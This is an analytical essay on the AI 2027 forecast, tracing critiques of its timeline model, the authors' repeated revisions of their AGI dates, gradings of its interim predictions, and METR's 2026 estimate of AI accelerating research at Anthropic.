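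He also argued that the scenario was a chain of longshots. He assumed, generously in his view, that eight critical conditions were independent and each had a 5% chance, which gave the whole scenario odds of about 4 in 100 billion. Those odds include an ending in which AI has replaced humanity, so they have little bearing on when AGI will arrive. AGI could come in 2027 even if almost every detail of the story is wrong. The conditions are also not independent, since a company with reliable AI agents would find the later steps easier.

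His point about delay is stronger. If each stage depends on the one before, a single late stage delays all the later ones. Several readers raised the more general problem that a scenario built from the most likely next steps tends to reach its end too early. Lifland replied that the year was the peak of a separate forecast for the superhuman coder, not the sum of the steps, and that the authors had chosen the events partly to make a plausible whole. This is a fair defense of the starting date, but it does less to defend the speed of later events in the story, and it depends heavily on the separate forecast.

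### What titotal found in the timeline model

That forecast came from a program of about 300 lines. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

The simpler version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. It starts at 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and runs until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough, and Lifland thought ten years. They each gave about 40% to an "exponential" case, in which the doubling time stays constant, and about 40% to a "superexponential" case, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In the superexponential case, the time needed for n doublings is:

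4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes about ten doublings, or 29 months, compared with 45 months at a constant rate. Reaching Lifland's takes a little over six more doublings, which add less than eight months on this curve but would add more than two years at a constant rate. So their very different views about what a superhuman coder requires made little difference.

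The initial time horizon hardly matters either. Titotal noted that an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would still pass a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029. A Reddit user cut the initial horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Titotal accepted that a curve that goes to infinity can still be a good approximation for a few years, but its shape then needs support. The authors had offered little support for theirs, and they had fixed the 10% figure without any uncertainty, though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points, and they fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The choice between them therefore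 depended on the forecasters' judgment.

Even in its "exponential" case, the model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research well before automating it. When Titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second version, "benchmarks and gaps", which starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code used dates that each forecaster had chosen. Titotal at first called this a falsehood. After finding the chosen dates in one of the write-up's tables, Titotal withdrew the word but still said readers would get the wrong idea.

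The team had also circulated a misleading graph. It showed METR's data on a steep curve that did not come from either version of the model, and Kokotajlo had posted a new result as consistent with that curve. When Lifland plotted actual simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that the graph did not represent them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo awarded titotal a $500 bounty. They promised to fix the graph and explain the role of judgment more clearly, and they dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They kept their approach, arguing that forecasters have to estimate some of the most important factors because nobody has data on them, and they considered their model the least bad one available. At first they wrote that the critique would not change their overall median much. Lifland later added that it plausibly would, and in July his median moved from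 2031 to 2033. He had already posted a revised model on 8 June, before titotal published, with medians of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder, two years later than before.

"Least bad" may well have been true, but it is a weak defence of a forecast. If the answer depends on the shape of the curve, and the authors chose that shape by judgment, the model mainly reflects what they already believed. Those beliefs are worth something, since Kokotajlo and Lifland have good forecasting records, but they are weaker evidence than the simulations and graphs suggested.

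### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Greenblatt published a revised forecast, along with his evidence, for when AI could fully automate AI research and development. At the start of the year he had given this a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

The very fast progress he had thought plausible for 2025 would have come from much more reinforcement learning and much larger training runs. METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer term. But the speed-up may have been a one-off gain from OpenAI's o3. He expected it to double about every 170 days for the next two years.

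From there he worked out why 2029 had become less likely. At 170 days per doubling, AI would take another four years to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, and he put the chance of that at about 25%. He guessed that AI would automate research engineering about two years after reaching that level, and AI research as a whole three to eighteen months later.

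The sizes of the two changes fit this reasoning. Moving from 25% to 15% implies evidence of a little under two to one against automation by 2029, and moving from 50% to 45% implies only about 1.2 to one against automation by 2033. Greenblatt shifted half of the ten points he took from the years before 2029 to the next four years. He also said that a year of above-trend progress made the trend more likely to last, but he thought the absence of a jump outweighed this.

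One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. His case depended mainly on the whole year's trend, so the objection weakens only part of it. He also made a testable forecast of 170-day doublings, and METR's figures for 2026 have since shown much faster growth.

Kokotajlo recommended Greenblatt's analysis and agreed with its direction, but gave his own median as the end of 2029. Greenblatt attributed much of their remaining disagreement to the chance that horizons would grow at double his expected rate before AI could handle month-long tasks. He put that chance at 10% to 15% and thought Kokotajlo put it at about 35%. Kokotajlo gave much less detail about his own revision, so outsiders can only roughly judge its size.

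### "Longer than 2027 when we published"

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how sentiment in the AI world swung away from short timelines in the second half of 2025. In October, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained of "over-prediction" in the industry. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that had worked on the April forecast, quoted him in its retrospective, *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025).

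In November Kokotajlo posted that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when it published *AI 2027* and were now "a bit longer still". An OpenAI employee known as roon replied "bro what", and Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included the exchange. To many readers it looked as if the team had waited until the 2027 date became awkward and then denied predicting it.

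The record supports Kokotajlo. He had announced the 2028 median two months before publication, Alexander had repeated it on launch day, and the footnote was on the front page from the start. These dated statements show that he did not invent a more cautious forecast after the event. But the reply does not address the complaint about the title. The authors put their boldest number in the project's name and their medians where few people would look. They did not correct the impression this gave until 22 November, more than seven months after publication, when they added the foreword note about their mode without changing the forecast.

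Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. A median of around 2030 makes AGI by the end of 2029 only slightly less likely than not. Kokotajlo still saw a roughly 50% chance of AGI within about five years. Marcus had written in the spring that he highly doubted AGI would arrive within three years but could not promise that it wouldn't within ten.

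### The December model and the January headlines

In late December 2025 the authors released the AI Futures Model, which replaced both April versions and put full coding automation three to five years later. The change came mostly from a new assumption that AI would speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding. Titotal had criticised the old model's assumption about this speedup.

News reports in January described Kokotajlo as retreating from his forecast. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of the Guardian's story, reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines, then compared that guess with the new model's dates, the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

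This compared a mode with something closer to a median, and it also confused Lifland's forecast with Kokotajlo's. The model's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default, as its introduction stated, and the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and others had presented them as Kokotajlo's view. The error was large because Lifland's AGI median was four years later than Kokotajlo's. The organisation later changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings. Kokotajlo's own AGI median moved from 2028, as of April, to December 2030, as of January.

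### New evidence or a repaired model

Some of the lengthening in 2025 was a response to events. AI progress did not jump that year as Greenblatt had thought it might, the world fell somewhat behind the scenario, and AI tools helped programmers less than many had assumed. Kokotajlo seems to have revised his forecasts in August and November mainly because of such evidence.

Lifland's lengthening came more from the modelling. His median was 2035 in mid-2024, before the first model existed. Early results from that model helped bring it down to 2032 and then 2031. Corrections helped move it back to 2033, and the replacement model returned it to 2035. Much of his lengthening in 2025 therefore seems to have reversed an earlier shortening that a faulty model had helped cause.

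Removing it was right, because a forecaster who learns that a model was wrong should stop counting its output as evidence. The timing suggests that the repair was not an excuse. The revision that moved the model's medians came in June 2025, two and a half years before the end of 2027. Lifland released it before titotal's critique was public, and he and Kokotajlo then accepted further corrections. The authors also left the old forecasts online.

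The revised forecast still depends on judgment nearly as much as the original did. The new model still has a setting for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, and when one user set it so that doublings get no easier, the model predicted full coding automation in 2042. Lifland also adjusts the results by hand. In January he put coding automation about a year and a half later than the model did, and AGI about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. He published both adjustments with his reasons. The organisation's January summary lists the outputs of the old and new models together, so readers can see the total change but not how much of it came from new data and how much from new equations.

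The authors also changed their coding milestone. The April forecasts were for the superhuman coder, while the December model forecasts an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This requirement is somewhat weaker and should be met sooner, so comparing the two dates understates the delay. The authors did not use the change to hide their revised views, since it does not affect the AGI medians, which lengthened by years. It could still complicate scoring the April forecast. If a company has an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 but no superhuman coder, the milestone named in April 2025 will not have arrived.

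## Scoring AI 2027 against its own interim predictions

*AI 2027* makes predictions for 2025 and 2026 that readers can already check. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and gave figures for benchmark scores, company revenue, computing power and the speed of AI research. They graded these predictions themselves in February and August 2026.

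### How the authors measure the pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes a four-step method. A forecaster writes a detailed path for the future, waits a while, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving along the path, then speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match. This speed is called the "pace of progress", where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast.

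For a single metric, the pace is the time a change took in the scenario divided by the time it took in reality. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out at the start of April 2025. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it by October. Counting to the end of June gives three months in the scenario and six in reality, a pace of 50%. Counting only to the start of June gives two months out of six, or 33%. The authors calculated 44%. The early scores are rough because so little time had passed that a few weeks make this much difference.

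The choice of data can matter even more. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. In the AI 2027 team's own grading, it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The LessWrong post *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) instead counted scores that companies obtained by running a model many times in parallel and selecting an answer. Those scores reached 80% in August and 82% by the end of September, so the post judged progress to be about a month behind the scenario. One commenter pointed out that a result due in four months had taken more than five. Another estimated that progress on the original version of OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, was about 46% slower than predicted.

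### The gradings of 2026

The February grading covered events up to the end of 2025 and put progress on the quantitative metrics at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The authors grouped their 15 predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gave results from 58% to 66%. The mean of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. The authors preferred the categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they were more certain about how much of it companies would have than about what it would achieve. That reason is sensible, and the choice lowered their own score. But the range from 58% to 84% shows the method's precision better than the single figure of 65%.

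OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on pace, although the authors doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. METR's time horizon at 80% success was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical simulation where the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace on the mistaken graph that the team had circulated. The simulation is the right test of the model, but anyone who had relied on the graph had reason to expect faster progress.

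The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace too. AI agents impressed people in demonstrations but were unreliable in practice, and coding agents had begun to change programmers' work. The leading company was zero to two months ahead of its rivals, instead of three to nine as in the scenario. These grades deserve less weight than those for the numerical predictions. The authors admitted that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. Readers of the grading objected that a prediction of "frequently updated" models was too vague to score. Another reader thought the authors had overstated progress towards bioweapon capabilities, since Anthropic had not demonstrated the danger and had tightened its safeguards because it could not rule it out.

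A note added to the grading in July raised the estimated pace to about 75% of the scenario's. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and how they were combined. By then, revenue was well ahead of the scenario. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared Anthropic's revenue of about $65 billion with the $38 billion that the scenario gave its largest company in September 2026. He ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate of the forecasts he scored.

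The August update also listed clear misses. The AI Futures Project called public salience, or how prominent AI is in people's minds, its "biggest predictive error". AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, but the survey they had chosen showed no change. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, but still counted the prediction as a miss. Their mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", described the Chinese Communist Party consolidating the country's AI projects and prioritizing the acquisition of computing power, and as far as they could tell neither had happened. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal hackers and insiders by then, and they thought OpenAI and Anthropic were not. They did better on how far Chinese models would lag, predicting about six months when the measured gap was about seven.

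### From a pace to a date

To turn a pace into a new date, the authors stretch the scenario from the day they published it:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) / pace

AI 2027 was published a quarter of the way through 2025 (2025.25), and the August update placed the scenario's Automated Coder at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 1.75 years become 2.33, and the new date is 2027.6, or mid-2027. The published result for 60% is early 2028. A February calculation applied 65% to the whole "takeoff" from coding automation to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, and gave a takeoff running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same arithmetic gives the other dates in this table.

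| Pace since April 2025 | Coding automation (start of 2027 in the scenario) | Superintelligence (end of 2027 in the scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The delay grows with the distance to the milestone, so a pace of 75% postpones coding automation by seven months and superintelligence by eleven. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and using that date instead of the start of the year moves the projected date about three months later at the same pace.

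The formula also assumes that the average pace since publication will continue. A pace of 75% means that by mid-August 2026 events had reached the point the scenario placed in mid-April 2026, about eight and a half months before coding automation. If events then moved at the scenario's full speed, coding automation would arrive in May 2027. At half speed, it would arrive in January 2028. The average since April 2025 doesn't show which speed is more likely, so forecasters also need to look at the recent trend separately.

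In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers. Adjusting their model for this moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They did not treat this range as their forecast. In August, Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder date by only one month to account for it, because his other methods already gave similar answers.

### The dispute over uplift

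"AI software R&D uplift", the metric most central to AI 2027, scored worst. It measures how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, this speed-up produces better AI, which speeds up research further. The blog Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, and that it stood at only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. The blog also argued that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are not direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world.

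Kokotajlo replied that the 17% came mainly from a change in the starting estimate. When the team wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and the team later decided that its estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high. To use invented numbers, suppose the team had thought that AI made research 10% faster in April 2025 and predicted that it would be 25% faster by the following February. If they now believe the true figures were zero and 12.5%, the speedup has grown by 12.5 points instead of the predicted 15, which is 83% of the predicted pace. Measured from the original 10% estimate, it has grown by only 2.5 points, or 17% of the predicted pace.

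So the low score does not mean that uplift was growing at a sixth of the predicted speed. Lifland, a co-author of the forecast, described it in his reply as a pace 17% slower than predicted. That would be a far milder result, and it does not fit the February grading, where uplift at the end of 2025 was about where the forecast had originally put it at the start of that year. Second Thoughts had still found a real miss, because if AI must reach a certain level of uplift to automate research, starting lower delays automation even when growth is as fast as expected. The August update accepted that uplift was behind schedule.

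Lifland and Kokotajlo had a better answer to the charge that benchmarks and buildings had raised the average. Second Thoughts had put revenue at 80% of the prediction, but Lifland explained that this figure averaged revenue with valuation. Revenue had been ahead of the prediction all along, and valuation was about on trend by the time of the exchange. Kokotajlo argued that revenue is fairly direct evidence of real-world capability, because customers pay for what AI does. The critic corrected the post in two places but still argued that combined revenue of about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic, though extraordinary for such a young technology, was low for models as capable as their benchmark scores implied.

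Strong revenue shows that AI is useful, but customers could spend heavily on AI that does little for AI research. Later evidence on AI's contribution to that research favoured AI 2027. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated from a METR report that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Another weakness of the August grading is that it uses different metrics from February's. The authors disclosed that they had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions, and had stopped grading the leading Chinese company's computing power because they had too little data. There is a reasonable case for dropping results that describe AI a year earlier, but the removed benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst results, so some of the rise from 65% may come from the change in metrics.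 Dropping the computing predictions, which were mostly on pace, would have had the opposite effect. A second August figure, calculated on the February metrics, would have shown how much progress had sped up.

### How other forecasters did on 2025

*AI 2027* looks different beside other people's forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress to the end of that year. The AI Digest ran the survey, recruiting most respondents through X and its newsletter, and the AI Futures Project helped with the analysis. The respondents were far from typical, as half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

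| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
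| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting scores were out of date almost immediately, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, while the survey was still open. The starting revenue was also too low, because it used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third overall, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark but had "completely bombed" the revenue question, with a forecast of about $17 billion.

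Epoch concluded that forecasters as a group had little to learn from overshooting on SWE-bench Verified, but that individuals with more extreme forecasts might. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but they were about as accurate overall as people with later dates, whose very slight advantage was not statistically significant. Someone can have a long timeline because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks have little to do with AGI. Epoch cited Lifland's disagreement with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, as an example of a dispute over how benchmarks relate to AGI.

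*AI 2027* and the survey group did about equally well on the benchmarks, so those results hardly help to decide between 2027 and 2045. The revenue result is more informative. It should lead people who expected AI to become useful slowly to update, and it favours *AI 2027*, which came within about 10% of OpenAI's revenue, while the survey group, though unusually bullish, was too low by nearly half. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because *AI 2027* was published several months after the survey began and had newer figures. Both *AI 2027* and the survey group overestimated public concern.

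### When "slower" would become "wrong"

The pace method cannot refute *AI 2027* by itself, because any pace above zero produces a date. If the pace were 10%, the formula would put coding automation in October 2042, and someone could still describe the scenario as on track but slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo allow that events could go in a different direction, but they give no threshold for deciding that they have.

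The interim figures also came without probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much a miss should count against the forecast. For 2026, by contrast, Cotra named five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably would not, and she expected to get about four right in each group. One task in the second group was writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. She recounts in *hurtling through 2026* (2026) that she first decided this prediction had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous. Scoring dated predictions still requires judgment, but readers of hers know in advance how many misses would be too many.

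AI 2027 names several markers for the end of 2026, including $55 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company, a valuation of $2.5 trillion and an uplift of 1.9 times. Anthropic passed the revenue marker by September. The time horizon marker is less useful because the original model implies about three working weeks at 80% success, while the newer model implies about a year. A horizon of two months would be ahead of schedule under the original model and far behind under the newer one. The marker can test the forecast only if the forecasters choose one model before the result is known.

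Even a perfect score on these markers would not settle the main disagreement. One sceptic who commented on the October 2025 LessWrong post expected technical progress to follow the scenario until the start of 2027. The sceptic's forecast diverges from the scenario at Agent-2, a fictional model that, on the sceptic's reading, makes human researchers useful but no longer necessary. A reader of Second Thoughts similarly described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap, and argued that the first does not imply the second.

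The best test is what happens after AI automates coding. In AI 2027, superintelligence follows within a year, which becomes 16 months if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace and 20 months at 60%. If AI research were moving only a little faster three years after a leading company stopped needing human programmers, AI 2027 would have been wrong about how AI progress works, and later dates would not fix the forecast. The measured pace has risen so far, but if it fell at every grading, the projected date would keep moving later, which would be an earlier warning.

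Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who oppose the *AI 2027* view, argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society gradually. They have also accepted a test. In a joint article with the *AI 2027* team for Asterisk, they say their own view will have failed or stopped being useful if "strong AGI" is developed and deployed within the next decade.

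## How the same authors shortened their forecasts in 2026

The *AI 2027* authors started 2026 with later forecasts than they had held at publication. They moved their forecasts much earlier in April, very slightly earlier in August, and earlier again in November, when all of them predicted that AI research would be automated in 2027.

### April: faster doublings

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their AGI medians moved about a year and a half earlier, which reversed roughly half of the delay they had added since *AI 2027* came out.

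The authors shortened their forecasts mainly because of METR's time horizon. METR's new version of the measure showed a faster trend, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the fast growth of the previous two years. The authors had assumed that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. At a constant rate, ten doublings would take 40 months by Kokotajlo's new estimate, down from 55.

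Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. Both effects are smaller in the authors' model, where doublings speed up over time. The definition of the milestone did not change, but this part of the revision came from his impression of a single AI model. He published both figures, so readers who don't share that impression can discount the change.

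The authors also cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner, but noted that many other researchers did not.

### August: new methods and a condition

By August the authors had lost some confidence in the time horizon. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. The simple form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals:

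time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that the doubling time was 5 months. This gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The date depends heavily on the starting uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, which would move the date to September 2027. A METR study found an uplift of at most 1.2, which would move it to May 2029, although METR thought its study understated the effect.

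Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs to all three. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing the values.

From August, their forecasts also explicitly assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. Their documentation had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, but some of the authors had been assuming there would be none.

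### What METR measured at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published a report on whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. For the main measurement they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. They included unreleased models, dating each from when most employees could use it.

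METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several other figures from the report, which vary widely. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The right-hand column below applies that share to the amount by which each figure exceeds 1. For example, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

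| METR's estimate | Pace compared with before | Pace due to AI alone, at an 80% share |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Overall rates that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 1.2 to 2.6 |

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also used other evidence to reach its overall judgment of "around twice", and the team was not unanimous.

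The 80% figure is even less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help other developers speed up. METR took no payment and could disclose where redactions affected its findings, so its judgment deserves more weight than a company's announcement, though readers still have to take much of it on trust.

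Even the public graph can be read in more than one way. A forum user redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that the scores also fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The distinction between a jump and a faster rate matters to forecasters because only a faster rate would keep bringing dates forward.

### Why a doubling would be so large

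In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explained why a twofold acceleration is not modest for a company full of AI agents. AI models improve through more training compute and better algorithms, so if training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed. Cotra estimated that algorithmic progress would need to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widened this to 2 to 3 because AI might not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

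Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose progress is proportional to the square root of the product of the two, so that they matter equally. If experiment compute is unchanged, doubling progress requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine. Cotra added that the easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up, so sustaining the faster pace might take about ten times the labour.

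In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Even half of Cotra's figure would be far above what the *AI 2027* team had been assuming. One of the team's inputs in August was Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate that AI multiplied research labour by 1.7.

### Filtering the model's runs

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published their November update. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. SAR is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers over the best human team working without AI. In the update, they all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which is what they mean by AGI, would arrive before 2028.

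One of their methods was to filter the runs of their existing model. Each run draws a set of assumptions from the authors' probability distributions and calculates a possible future from them, including how much AI speeds up progress at each point. In November they kept the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI in that month and discarded the rest. This is Bayesian updating in its most literal form:

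P(date given speedup) = P(date and speedup) / P(speedup)

To use invented numbers, suppose 300 of 10,000 runs match the speedup, and SAR arrives by mid-2027 in 180 of those 300. The revised probability of SAR by mid-2027 is then 60%, regardless of the results of the other 9,700 runs.

The filtered runs had a median of February 2027. The authors then added a second condition, that AI had made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, and the median moved later, even though an early speedup sounds like evidence for a fast future. It moved later because, in the runs that matched only the November condition, AI's effect had typically grown faster than a rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November.

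If AI's contribution above normal speed rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, it doubles every 3.3 months; if it starts at 0.1 instead, it doubles every 2.1 months. If those rates continued, progress would reach five times normal speed about eight months later in the first case and five months later in the second. The May figure therefore rules out some of the steepest paths.

The authors also tried several simpler projections.

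| Method | Projected date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
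| Filtering the full model to match November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on information from Anthropic, so they are not independent. If Anthropic's figures overstate the change, several of the dates will be too early.

### What the surprise does to trust in the model

The filter also exposed a problem with the model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Someone who trusted the model should therefore have doubted METR's central estimate. Suppose the runs gave 4% to a speedup of about 1.7 and 30% to one of about 1.3, and METR was three times as likely to report what it did if the true speedup was 1.7. Then 1.3 would still be more probable, by 30 to 12, but filtering for 1.7 excludes it.

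Someone who trusts METR's estimate should instead lose trust in the model. Suppose a forecaster had 80% trust in the model and 20% in a rival that gave the speedup a 30% chance. The rival is illustrative. After the surprise, Bayes' rule gives:

trust in the model = (0.80 × 0.04) / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.032 / 0.092 ≈ 35%

If the rival had given the speedup only a 10% chance, trust in the model would fall to about 62%. Either way, the filtered date of February 2027 deserves less confidence than its precision suggests, because it depends on outcomes that were unlikely under a model that has just performed badly.

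The authors published the 4% figure themselves and looked for faults in the model, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions. One possible fault is the assumption of smaller speedups before full automation, which they introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). METR's estimate directly contradicts that assumption.

### Responsiveness or noise

Kokotajlo's AGI median went from 2028 to the end of 2030 and then back towards 2027 in about nineteen months. That much movement is not in itself a sign of irrationality. Suppose his probability of AGI before 2028 went from 40% to 20% and then to 50%. The squared changes add up to 0.13. Under Augenblick and Rabin's test, a rational forecaster who starts at 40% should average a total of 0.24 by the time the answer is known.

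The reasons for each change are better evidence. In 2025 the authors responded to slower progress than their scenario described and to faults in their old model. In April 2026 they responded to METR's published measurements, which showed the time horizon doubling faster. In each case, the evidence supports a revision in the direction the authors chose. METR's November estimate does not show that they were wrong to lower their estimate of early speedups, because AI could have helped researchers very little in early 2025 and a great deal by late 2026.

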